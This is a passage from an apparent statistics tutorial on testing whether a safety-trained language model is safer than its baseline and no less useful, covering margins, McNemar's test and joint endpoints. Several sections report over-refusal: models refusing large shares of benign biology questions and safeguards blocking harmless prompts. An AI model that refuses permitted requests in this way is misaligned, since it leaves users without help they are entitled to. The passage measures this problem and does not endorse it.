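An absolute margin is a fixed number of points, while a relative margin is a proportion of the baseline's score or error rate. The choice between score and error rate matters a great deal. Vendors of compressed models often advertise "99% recovery", for example, meaning that the model keeps 99% of the original's accuracy. If the original is 98% accurate, that allows a loss of almost one point, which means nearly 50% more wrong answers.

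If every failure takes the same work to fix, an absolute margin is appropriate, because two more failures in 100 tasks add the same work at any level of accuracy. But each failure may cause more trouble as a model improves, because people who use a model that is right 98% of the time may stop checking its answers and so miss more of the new mistakes. This is a good reason for a smaller margin near 100% accuracy, though not necessarily one as small as 0.13 points. Even if the two models disagreed on only 2% of questions, a test with that margin would need almost 90,000 questions for 80% power. A harder set of questions from the same kind of work may be more practical. The interval must match the kind of margin the developer chooses, so a relative margin needs an interval for the ratio.

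Over-refusal raises the same problem at the other end of the scale, because most models refuse very few ordinary requests. In the running example, refusals tripled from 20 with B to 60 with S, a rise of only 2 points. A developer who applied the 2-point accuracy margin to refusals could accept an increase that users would find very annoying. Over-refusal needs its own margin, perhaps half a point, which is one more refusal in 200 harmless requests.

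A relative margin, such as "no more than 1.5 times as many refusals", is hard to test when B refuses few questions. B refused 20 of 2,000 questions, so its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%. If it had refused none, the ratio would be undefined.

Another option is to cap the refusal rate itself. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, allows safeguards to intervene on at most 20% of legitimate questions. On one set of these questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused 33.1% and 32.0% before the researchers added any safeguard, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. The two Claude models would therefore miss the cap even with a safeguard that blocked no additional questions, while the other two could go from no refusals to 20% and still meet it. A cap is useful for deciding whether a system is good enough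 to deploy, but it can't show that a change left the system no less useful.

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. In the same study, one safeguard for Claude Opus intervened on 3.7% of questions from LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark, but on 23 of 47 (49%) benign prompts from *RefusalBench*. A margin of half a percentage point might suit everyday requests but be impossible to test on prompts written to resemble dangerous ones.

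### Whether a safer model deserves a wider margin

An expected gain in safety isn't a good reason to accept a larger loss of usefulness from S. The European Medicines Agency says that "a modest loss in efficacy may be acceptable" when a drug has a meaningful advantage elsewhere, such as fewer side effects. But it doesn't accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin, because a company planning a trial doesn't yet know whether the advantage exists. The agency wants the trial to demonstrate the advantage first, and then weighs it against the loss.

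A joint claim already requires the developer to show that S is safer. If they can't, the whole claim fails, however wide the margin for usefulness, so nobody would be accepting a larger loss of usefulness in return for a safety gain that was only assumed.

This reply is right about the order of events, but a superiority test shows only that S is safer, not that the gain is large enough to justify the wide margin. A gain of half a point would allow the same margin as a gain of 4 points. The developer could solve this by stating in advance how much usefulness it would give up for each unit of safety. *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints* (2026) does this for drug trials. Researchers choose a meaningful difference in efficacy, *δ*, and a meaningful difference in safety, *d*, and treat the two as equally valuable. If *δ* and *d* are equal,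 a patient who responds but has a side effect scores 0.5, and so does a patient with neither a response nor a side effect.

Setting the limit for a language model also requires knowing what share of requests are harmful, because harmful and ordinary requests are not equally common. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the 4-point safety gain in the running example prevents 0.04 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. The 0.8-point loss of usefulness adds about 8 wrong answers, or 200 for each harmful answer prevented. That could be an excellent trade if the harmful answers would help someone make a weapon, but a poor one if they are rude jokes.

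A gain in safety doesn't make S "no less useful", even if it far outweighs the loss of usefulness. A patient who takes a slightly weaker drug also gets its milder side effects, but the people who get more wrong answers from S are mostly not the people its safety training protects. A wider margin would let the developer call S "no less useful" despite a larger loss to those users. The gain in safety can be a good reason to release S, and the developer can argue that openly, but it is not a reason to change the margin. For drugs, the agency similarly suggests showing that the new drug beats placebo and then, separately, that it has the expected advantage. The developer's equivalent claim would be that S is safer than B and still more useful than B's predecessor.

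### Margins in recent AI papers

Many AI papers that claim equal performance set no margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched the original, and none of them stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was the measured result.

The papers that do set a margin cover a wide range of subjects. Brom and Weigang compare models that choose from a list of options. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) tests whether a detection model works equally well across groups. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) compares models at Microsoft that turn written instructions into workflows for customer service centres. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies when models should use tools instead of reasoning for longer,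 and *Stateful CARS* (2026) tests a method for making AI agents follow policies.

| Paper | Margin | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | 2 points | The margin that Singh considers implicit in the field |
| Brom and Weigang | 2 points | The smallest difference that 2,000 questions could resolve |
| *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* | 2 points | Comparison with wider margins in three clinical trials |
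| Iyer and colleagues | 5 points | A "strict operating tolerance" |
| Iyer and colleagues, second comparison | 7 points | The margin the result would have passed, found afterwards |
| *The Deterministic Horizon* | 5 points | Equal to the effect the test was meant to rule out |
| *NOLLI* | 10 points | The tolerance used to set puzzle difficulty |
| *Stateful CARS* | 10 points | Declared in the study's protocol |

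None of these reasons shows how much loss users would accept. Iyer and colleagues come closest. A person reviews each workflow before it goes live, and they explain that better first attempts save rounds of correction. The reference model produced valid workflows for about 80% of instructions. A 5-point loss would mean one more correction for every 20 instructions. If Iyer and colleagues had said that administrators would accept this, the margin would have had a practical justification.

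The comparison with clinical trials is weak support for the margin. One of the trials tested shorter and lower-dose antibiotic treatment for children with pneumonia, using a margin of 8 points. The number of treatment failures doctors will accept in those children has no bearing on how many errors are acceptable from a detection model, so a margin four times stricter than the trial's may still be too loose.

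Brom and Weigang are unusually clear that they based their margin on the resolution of the measurement, not on the consequences of errors, and they advise anyone for whom errors are serious to use a smaller one. Researchers have a strong incentive to choose a margin this way, because halving it quadruples the number of questions needed. Singh estimates that if a compressed model is as accurate as the original, showing equivalence on MMLU, the general knowledge test, typically takes 962 questions with a margin of 3 points, 2,164 with 2 points and 8,656 with 1 point. But the European Medicines Agency considers it bad practice to adopt an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a meaningful loss. In its view, the researchers should instead acknowledge that they can't show what they wanted to show.

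The margin has to be smaller than the smallest effect that matters. *The Deterministic Horizon* set 5 points as the smallest effect that would support an explanation based on a model's preferences, but also used 5 points as its margin. As the paper acknowledges, ruling out differences larger than 5 points does not rule out an effect of about that size.

*NOLLI* took its 10-point margin for comparing English with Korean from the tolerance it used to set puzzle difficulty. The researchers adjusted their puzzles until a reference model's accuracy was within 10 points of a target, such as 50% for medium difficulty. On the English versions of the translated puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8%, a difference of 7.6 points. A margin wider than the gap between two leading models is too generous for a claim that safety training left a model no less useful.

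Even with a generous margin, a test with very few tasks can be inconclusive. *Stateful CARS* used only 15 different tasks, and four of its six sets of runs failed the 10-point test because the intervals were too wide. The paper concludes that it would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks, and doesn't treat the failures as evidence of harm. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) includes this distinction in its decision rule for compressed models, using a 3-point margin. A compression method is "equivalent" if the whole interval lies within the margin, "meaningfully worse" if the whole interval lies beyond the margin on the side of loss, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

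Papers that use ratings sometimes derive the margin from how much the ratings vary. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that a difference starts to matter at half a standard deviation, a measure of how far individual ratings spread around the average. That would be 0.44 points on its five-point scale, but the paper uses a stricter margin of 0.25. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator, sets the margin as a fraction of the variation among the human annotators. This suits its question, since anyone who uses several annotators already accepts some disagreement among them. The drawback of both methods is that careless raters widen the margin, because their ratings vary more.

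### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tests whether models can tell that researchers have altered their internal computation, reports the smallest margin that its results would pass instead of choosing one. The paper does this so that the margin isn't left to the researchers' choice. It measures the probability that a model's report ranks a real alteration above a sham one, where 50% is guessing. The results rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points.

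For a usefulness test, the tightest margin is the distance from zero down to the lower end of the interval. If the interval for a change in accuracy ran from −1.9 to +0.3 points, the result would pass with any margin above 1.9 points.

The European Medicines Agency advises against reading a conclusion off the observed interval, which amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it is about to fail. According to the agency, this can raise the type I error rate if the trial also makes formal claims about secondary endpoints. Researchers who want to draw conclusions at several margins should plan a procedure that accounts for all of them.

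The warning is about claims, and the lower end of an interval is still a valid estimate of how large the loss could be. A bound of 0.15 points is also informative without a margin, because it is hard to think of a use where so small an advantage would matter. Larger bounds are more difficult to judge, because any result would pass if the margin were wide enough. Iyer and colleagues' system scored 3.5 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 and failed the 5-point test. It would have passed with a 7-point margin, but they called the result "near-parity" instead of claiming equivalence.

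*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls margins derived from the data "exclusion bounds". They show which effects the results rule out, but not whether the remaining effects are small enough to ignore. The paper treats one comparison as inconclusive because it considers the bound of 0.427 standard deviations too large to support a finding of no effect. Singh learned the same distinction during the audit, after using the largest loss each source had reported as that source's margin. This raised the number of claims with too few test questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew the analysis because a measured result is not a standard that anyone had adopted.

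The developer should base its verdict on S on the 2-point margin it fixed before the test. It can also publish the lower end of the interval so that users with different needs can apply their own margins. The invoice company, which can accept a loss of only 0.7 points, could then see whether the results are precise enough for its purposes.

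## Estimating the difference between two models and its uncertainty

The developer has fixed a margin of 2 points and measured a change in accuracy of −0.8 points. Comparing the change with the margin requires an interval around −0.8, and its width depends on the analysis. The same 2,000 questions can give an interval of −2.19 to +0.59 points or one of −3.65 to +2.05 points.

### Comparing the models question by question

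The wider interval is calculated as if each model had answered its own random set of questions. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of 0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + 0.692 × 0.308 / 2,000, or 1.45 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.85 points on either side of −0.8.

But B and S answered the same questions. If the set happened to contain many hard ones, both models scored lower, and that part of the error cancels out in the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by lining up the two models' answers to each question:

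| | S right | S wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B right** | 1,292 | 108 |
| **B wrong** | 92 | 508 |

The models agree on 1,800 questions. The other 200 are the discordant items, of which S lost *b* = 108 and gained *c* = 92. To find the standard error, give each of the *n* questions a score of −1 if S lost it, +1 if S gained it and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the difference in accuracy, (*c* − *b*)/*n*. The average of the squared scores is (*b* + *c*)/*n*, because every discordant item contributes 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by *n* gives the squared standard error. After rearranging:

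standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

For accuracy, the standard error is √(200 − 0.128) / 2,000, or 0.71 points. The interval runs from −2.19 to +0.59, so its lower end is just beyond the 2-point margin. Without pairing, the developer would need more than four times as many questions for the same precision.

Of the 1,000 harmful prompts, B alone complied with 70 and S alone complied with 30. The change in compliance rate from B to S is −4.0 points, with a standard error of 0.99 and an interval from −5.94 to −2.06. The developer should also read the 30 prompts that only S complied with, because the overall improvement doesn't show where S became less safe.

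The width of a paired interval depends mainly on the number of discordant items. In each row of this table, B scores 70.0% and S scores 69.2%:

| Questions lost | Questions gained | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 12 | −1.42 to −0.18 |
| 108 | 92 | −2.19 to +0.59 |
| 208 | 192 | −2.76 to +1.16 |

Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone, so developers should publish *b* and *c*. When they don't, readers can approximate the paired standard error of the difference with the ordinary standard error of one model's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two were about the same across many pairs of models and many tests of correctness. B's standard error is 1.02 points, which would put the interval at about −2.8 to +1.2. The true interval is narrower because S is a modified copy of B, and closely related models tend to disagree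 less.

Statisticians have used paired comparisons for decades. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave the formulas for language models and recommended that developers report paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the two models' scores. Wang suggests that the method is not widely used because it applies to pairs of models, while researchers usually publish a table with one score per model.

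### McNemar's test

The same table of right and wrong answers can also be used to test for a difference. If safety training had no effect on accuracy, each discordant question would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, which is based on this idea, compares (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) with the values that chance would produce. It gives the p-value of 0.26 that the developer reported.

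*When LLMs get significantly worse* uses an exact, one-sided version of the test. The p-value is the probability of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, so only losses count as evidence of damage. For S, the p-value is the probability of at least 108 heads in 200 tosses, about 14%.

The paper's researchers, who work at Amazon, used the test to look for damage in models that engineers had changed to run faster or use less memory. Most of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The researchers ran several Llama and Mistral models on a suite of six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. (They left out a mathematics benchmark for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which reduced its total to 20,282.) These are some of the results for two Llama models, with p-values from all the questions combined:

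| Model and change | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, rerun without changes | 163 | 168 | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| 8B, 8-bit version | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |
| 70B, 8-bit version | 346 | 306 | −0.20 points | 0.063 |
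| 70B, 8-bit attention | 453 | 395 | −0.29 points | 0.025 |

Even the unchanged 8B model got different results on 331 questions when the researchers reran it, because tiny rounding errors can change an answer. Switching software or hardware changed the result on up to 2.8% of questions. The test found no significant loss in any of these cases. Disagreement alone is therefore poor evidence of damage. The 8-bit version of the 8B model disagreed with the original on 8.7% of questions and the version with 8-bit attention on 9.0%, but losses clearly outnumbered gains only with 8-bit attention.

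That loss would have been easy to miss without pairing. If the two sets of scores were independent, the 95% interval would run from −1.65 to +0.07 points and include zero. The paired interval runs from −1.16 to −0.42 and excludes it.

The researchers combine the benchmark results in three ways. A pooled test, used for the p-values in the table, adds up all the losses and gains, so large benchmarks count for more. A "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its standard error and simulates how often chance would produce a loss at least that large. Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark and adds up their logarithms. In simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a small loss on every benchmark, the max drop test was best at detecting a loss on only one, and Fisher's method fell in between.

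The paper counts a model as damaged if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. Under this rule, an 8B model with 8-bit weights counts as damaged although its overall score fell by only 0.11 points. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it lost 17 correct answers and gained only 4. The pooled test did not detect this drop because GPQA supplies fewer than 5% of the questions.

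Passing these tests, like passing any ordinary test for a difference, doesn't establish non-inferiority. The 8B model with 8-bit attention failed, but its interval of −1.16 to −0.42 indicates a loss smaller than 2 points. S passed with a p-value of 0.14, but its interval extends to −2.19, so its loss could be larger than 2 points.

We can also express the margin in terms of the discordant items. If they make up a share *p* of all questions and a share *q* of them are losses, the loss in accuracy is *p*(2*q* − 1). If 10% of questions are discordant, a 2-point loss means 60% of them are losses. For S, 54% of the discordant items were losses.

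### Removing questions on which the models agree

Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect McNemar's test, so the Amazon researchers recommend removing questions likely to be of this kind. They ran the 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 on which the original and the 4-bit version differed.

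Removing questions saves computing time but makes the difference look larger. If the developer kept only the 200 discordant questions in the running example, S would have a net loss of 16 questions out of 200, or 8 points instead of 0.8. The developer therefore has to divide the margin by the share of questions kept, which raises it from 2 points to 20 in this example. Leaving it at 2 points would make the test ten times as strict as intended.

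This correction works only if losses and gains balance out among the removed questions, which may not be true after safety training. The procedure removes questions that B always answers correctly, but S might now refuse to answer some of them. In the running example, 30 of the 108 lost questions were new refusals. A test of usefulness should keep the questions that B always answers correctly, or at least a random sample of them with extra weight.

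### Related questions

The formula for the standard error assumes that each question provides independent evidence. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same problem in several languages. If S refuses to discuss a passage, it may fail every question about that passage, and five such failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

A clustered standard error allows for related questions changing together. If *dᵢ* is the change on question *i* (−1, 0 or +1) and *d̄* is the average change, the developer adds up *dᵢ* − *d̄* within each group, squares each group's total, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions, *n*. When the changes in a group are mostly on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger.

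Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

These figures are for single scores. Grouping may matter less for a difference, because pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that the two models share, but the developer has to check. If the 2,000 questions in the running example came in groups of five and the changes within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and the interval would widen to −2.44 to +0.84.

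Safety tests often contain many variants of a few original prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 harmful prompts into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages by translating them, rewording them and replacing key terms. The variants add some evidence, because a model often complied with some versions of a prompt and not others. But they all derive from the same 200 requests, so an analysis that treated every prompt as independent would greatly exaggerate how precisely the benchmark measures a model's response to other kinds of harmful request.

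Another way to handle groups is the bootstrap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it for questions with several paraphrases. The computer repeatedly draws a random set of whole questions, with all their paraphrases, and recalculates the result each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The paper also cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, and according to its documentation, all its methods are decades old.

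### Repeated answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Some of the discordant items in the running example are therefore due to chance rather than safety training. The developer can reduce this noise by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the scores.

To estimate the benefit, the developer can run B twice. Suppose the two runs disagree on 120 of the 2,000 questions, or 6%. Since the model hasn't changed, randomness must explain all of that disagreement. If S's answers vary about as much, randomness contributes about 0.06 to the variance of the change on each question, which is 0.10 in total. The other 0.04 comes from differences between questions in how safety training affected them. With *K* answers per question from each model, the standard error is

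√((0.04 + 0.06/*K*) / *n*)

With one answer per question, the interval extends 1.39 points on either side of the estimate. With five answers it extends 1.00 points. With an unlimited number it would still extend 0.88, so narrowing the interval below that requires more questions.

Wang found that randomness in the models' answers usually contributes more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models need to differ by about 12 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Pairing the comparison and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

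Repeated answers don't count as additional questions. If the developer ran both models ten times and got identical results every time, it would have 1,080 losses and 920 gains in 20,000 answers. Treating each answer as a separate question would give an interval of −1.24 to −0.36 percentage points, which looks like clear evidence of a small loss, although nine of the ten runs added no information. The correct method is to average each model's results on each question and calculate the standard error from the 2,000 differences.

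Averages can be fractions, so the coin-toss version of McNemar's test no longer applies. *When LLMs get significantly worse* replaces it with a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each question's difference many times and counts how often the overall loss is at least as large as the observed loss. The test also works for ratings. When the researchers tested a 4-bit model on a benchmark with continuous scores, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001, while first converting each score to right or wrong gave 0.042.

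Developers sometimes make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature setting. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature, because it can change the score. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and 100% across questions. Average accuracy is 67%, but it rises to 75% if the model always gives its most likely answer. Lowering the temperature may also fail to reduce the total error. On one coding test, Wang found about the same total error at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. The lower temperature made the answers more consistent but increased the differences between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce.

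### Small tests and rare failures

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works well for the running example, which has 200 discordant items for accuracy and 100 for safety. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that this method suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually gives intervals that are much too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, that are also easy to use.

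The problem is most obvious when a model never fails. If S complied with none of 300 harmful prompts, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. But a model that complies with 1% of such prompts has about a 5% chance of complying with none of 300, so the exact upper limit is about 1%. In general, the limit after *n* trials with no failures is roughly 3/*n*. At the stricter 2.5% level used for the joint claim, it is about 3.7/*n*, or 1.2% here.

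A Bayesian interval combines the results with a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, the upper limit after 300 successes is again about 1%. A prior that favours low rates gives a lower limit, so the developer needs to report the prior and show how much it affects the result.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, applies exact tests to claims that a model can't do something dangerous. The evaluator sets a threshold and tests whether the true success rate is below it. At the 2.5% level, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 370 trials without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,700. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations had too little power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The paper's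 sequential test, which checks results as they arrive, can reduce the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

Rare failures also make it hard to show that S is safer than B. If B complies with 3 of 1,000 prompts and S with none, the exact one-sided p-value is 1/8, the chance of three heads in a row. With five failures, all fixed, it is 1/32, or 3.1%, which is above the 2.5% threshold. The usual formula would give an interval of −0.94 to −0.06 points, wrongly suggesting that five are enough. Even if S adds no new failures, it must fix at least six. If B fails fewer than six times, this test can't show that S is safer, however good S is, so the developer needs more prompts or harder ones.

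### The questions in the test and the questions users ask

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a score can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

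The choice between generalized and benchmark accuracy can change the verdict on a model. The interval of −2.19 to +0.59 for S, which crosses the 2-point margin, is for generalized accuracy because it allows for how the result might differ on another set of questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers. If that contributes 0.06 to the variance, as in the example above, the interval narrows to between −1.87 and +0.27, which is inside the margin. But S's users won't be asking those 2,000 questions, so the narrower interval can't support the claim that S is no less useful to them.

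Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance *P* that a model answers a question correctly depends on its ability and the question's difficulty:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty

A mixed model treats the question difficulties as a random sample from a wider range. It estimates that range from the results, then calculates how accurate each language model would be across it. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's overview of the work, *New Report*, mixed models gave similar accuracies to simple averages but narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, which the evaluator should check.

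The same analysis can show whether to collect more answers or more questions. Several models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more on the table task, while repeating answers would improve it more on the fallacy task.

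A mixed model comparing S with B often gives results as odds ratios, as in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which uses mixed models to handle repeated answers on safety benchmarks. The developer has to convert these ratios into percentage points before comparing them with a margin in points. The mixed model should also allow safety training to affect some questions more than others. If it allows only for differences in difficulty, it assumes that training changed the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. That assumption is unlikely to hold when S has started refusing some topics, and it can make the interval too narrow.

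### One model or a training method

So far, the claim has been about S, the particular model the developer wants to release. Research papers usually make a broader claim, that a training method makes models safer without making them less useful. Training also involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so each run would produce a slightly different model. Testing S on a million questions would show very precisely how S compares with B, but not whether the next model trained the same way would do as well.

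The wording of the claim determines what has to vary in the experiment. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, gives the example of a three-model panel. The panel's ratings have a reliability of 0.98 if the claim covers only those three models, but 0.93 if it extends to any capable model. The tutorial recommends stating which claim the figure supports.

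For a claim about a training method, the training runs are the sample. Suppose the developer repeats the safety training with different random seeds and measures each resulting model's difference in accuracy from B. The first three runs give −0.8, +0.1 and −1.9 points, and two more give −0.4 and −1.5.

| Training runs | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First three | −0.87 points | −3.36 to +1.62 |
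| All five | −0.90 points | −1.90 to +0.10 |

With so few runs, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small because the spread between runs is itself uncertain. The correct multiplier, from the t-distribution, is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five.

Even the interval for five runs leaves out the error that comes from the choice of questions. All the models answered the same 2,000 questions, and Wang points out that repeating the training can't reveal how much that choice affects the result. A mixed model that treats both the questions and the training runs as random samples can account for both sources of error. To claim that the method works on other models too, the developer also has to try it on several baselines.

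*The Deterministic Horizon* shows what can go wrong with a small number of runs. It compared an ordinary prompt with one that encouraged longer reasoning, ran each condition three times, and based the equivalence test on the three averages. The differences were about 1 point or less, within the 5-point equivalence margin, and the test found the prompts equivalent. But these were reruns of the same models at a temperature of zero, so the averages differed only because of small variations in the servers and hardware. Their spread doesn't reflect how results would vary with retraining or a different choice of puzzles.

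The paper acknowledges this and calls the result suggestive. A bootstrap would not have helped, because three values can produce only ten different resamples, and the resulting interval is the range from the lowest value to the highest. McNemar's test on the 5,000 individual puzzles would have been stronger and needed no further runs. The researchers couldn't use it because they had saved the results for each prompt without linking the two results for the same puzzle.

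## Testing both parts of the claim together

The developer now has one interval for the change in harmful compliance and another for the change in accuracy. It needs a rule for deciding from both intervals whether the joint claim is supported. That rule affects how often developers will make false claims and how many questions they need to support true ones.

### Co-primary endpoints

Drug regulators call outcomes co-primary endpoints when a drug must succeed on all of them to be accepted as effective. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of migraine. A trial can require the drug both to free more patients from pain within two hours and to relieve the other symptom that bothers each patient most, such as nausea or sensitivity to light.

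Technology companies face a similar choice when they test a product change on some of their users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule that the streaming company Spotify uses. In one example, a change should make people play more minutes of music without reducing podcast listening by more than a set margin. Like the joint claim, this requires superiority on one endpoint and non-inferiority on the other.

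If *g* is the true reduction in harmful compliance, *d* the true change in accuracy and *m* the margin, the null hypothesis for the joint claim is

*g* ≤ 0 or *d* ≤ −*m*

The joint claim is false if the model is not safer or if it is less useful, so the developer has to rule out both possibilities. The standard method is to test each part separately and accept the joint claim only if both tests pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is the union of the two possibilities, and the developer rejects it only in the intersection of the two tests' rejection regions.

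### Why two tests need no correction

Researchers who run several tests often have to make each one stricter. If a trial counts as a success when either of two independent endpoints improves, and each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of a false success is about 5%. On the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, agency statistician John Lawrence compares this to the weather. If there is a 10% chance of rain on each of two days, the chance of rain on at least one of them is close to 20%.

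The joint claim doesn't have this problem because the developer needs both tests to pass. The proof takes three lines:

1. If the joint claim is false, at least one of its parts is false.
2. Both tests can pass only if the test of that false part passes.
3. The test of a false part passes at most 2.5% of the time, so both tests pass at most 2.5% of the time.

The proof holds whether or not the two results are related. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023), which deals with trials comparing two versions of a drug, gives the same argument for any number of tests. It also shows that the error rate reaches the full 2.5% when one part of the claim is only just false and the other tests are almost certain to pass. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains the result by pointing out that the researcher has only one opportunity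 to reject the combined null hypothesis by mistake, however many tests there are.

### The verdict on S

The table applies the rule to the running example. Its last row shows what would have happened if the developer had planned a test with 4,000 questions and found the same rates of losses and gains.

| Test | What the interval must do | 95% interval (points) | One-sided p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
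| Safety, 1,000 prompts | Lie below 0 | −5.94 to −2.06 | 0.00003 | Superior |
| Usefulness, 2,000 questions | Lie above −2 | −2.19 to +0.59 | 0.045 | Non-inferiority not shown |
| Usefulness, 4,000 questions | Lie above −2 | −1.78 to +0.18 | 0.008 | Non-inferior |

S is safer than B, but the interval for its accuracy extends 0.19 points beyond the margin, so the developer can't claim that S is both safer and no less useful. With 4,000 questions, S would still be 0.8 points less accurate in the test, but the developer could make that claim because the estimate would be more precise.

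The usefulness p-value of 0.045 comes from testing against the margin, unlike the developer's original p-value of 0.26. S fails because this p-value is not below 0.025. The p-value for the joint claim is the larger of the two in the table, so a stronger safety result can't make up for a weak usefulness result. The claim would also have failed if the safety p-value had been 0.045 and the usefulness p-value 0.00003, because S might not be safer.

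An expert team set up by the US pharmaceutical industry's trade association uses this kind of swap to check whether endpoints really are co-primary (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007, *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*). The team suggests asking whether the conclusion would change if the two endpoints exchanged results. If it would, one endpoint matters more than the other, and the researchers should reconsider whether both need to be primary. For the joint claim, exchanging the results would not change the conclusion.

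The developer can still say that S is safer if it planned to test safety first and to test usefulness only if S passed. It can then claim "safer" after S passes the first test and make the joint claim after S passes the second. The chance of making any false claim remains at most 2.5%. If S isn't safer, the developer makes a false claim only if the safety test wrongly passes S. If S is safer, only the joint claim can be false, which happens only if the usefulness test wrongly passes S. If the developer instead planned to advertise whichever half succeeded, it would have two chances to be wrong, and its error rate could rise to about 5%.

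Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric has become significantly worse, even if the loss is within the margin. Suppose S truly loses 0.8 points and the developer tests it on 20,000 questions. A typical interval would run from −1.24 to −0.36. The joint claim would hold, but Spotify's rule would reject S because the whole interval is below zero. With a smaller test, the same loss would usually not be significant, so the rule would not reject S for it. The joint claim doesn't need this extra check, since the margin already defines how much loss is acceptable. But a developer with such a result should report that S is slightly less accurate, because readers could easily take "no less useful" to mean that it lost nothing.

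### The price in power

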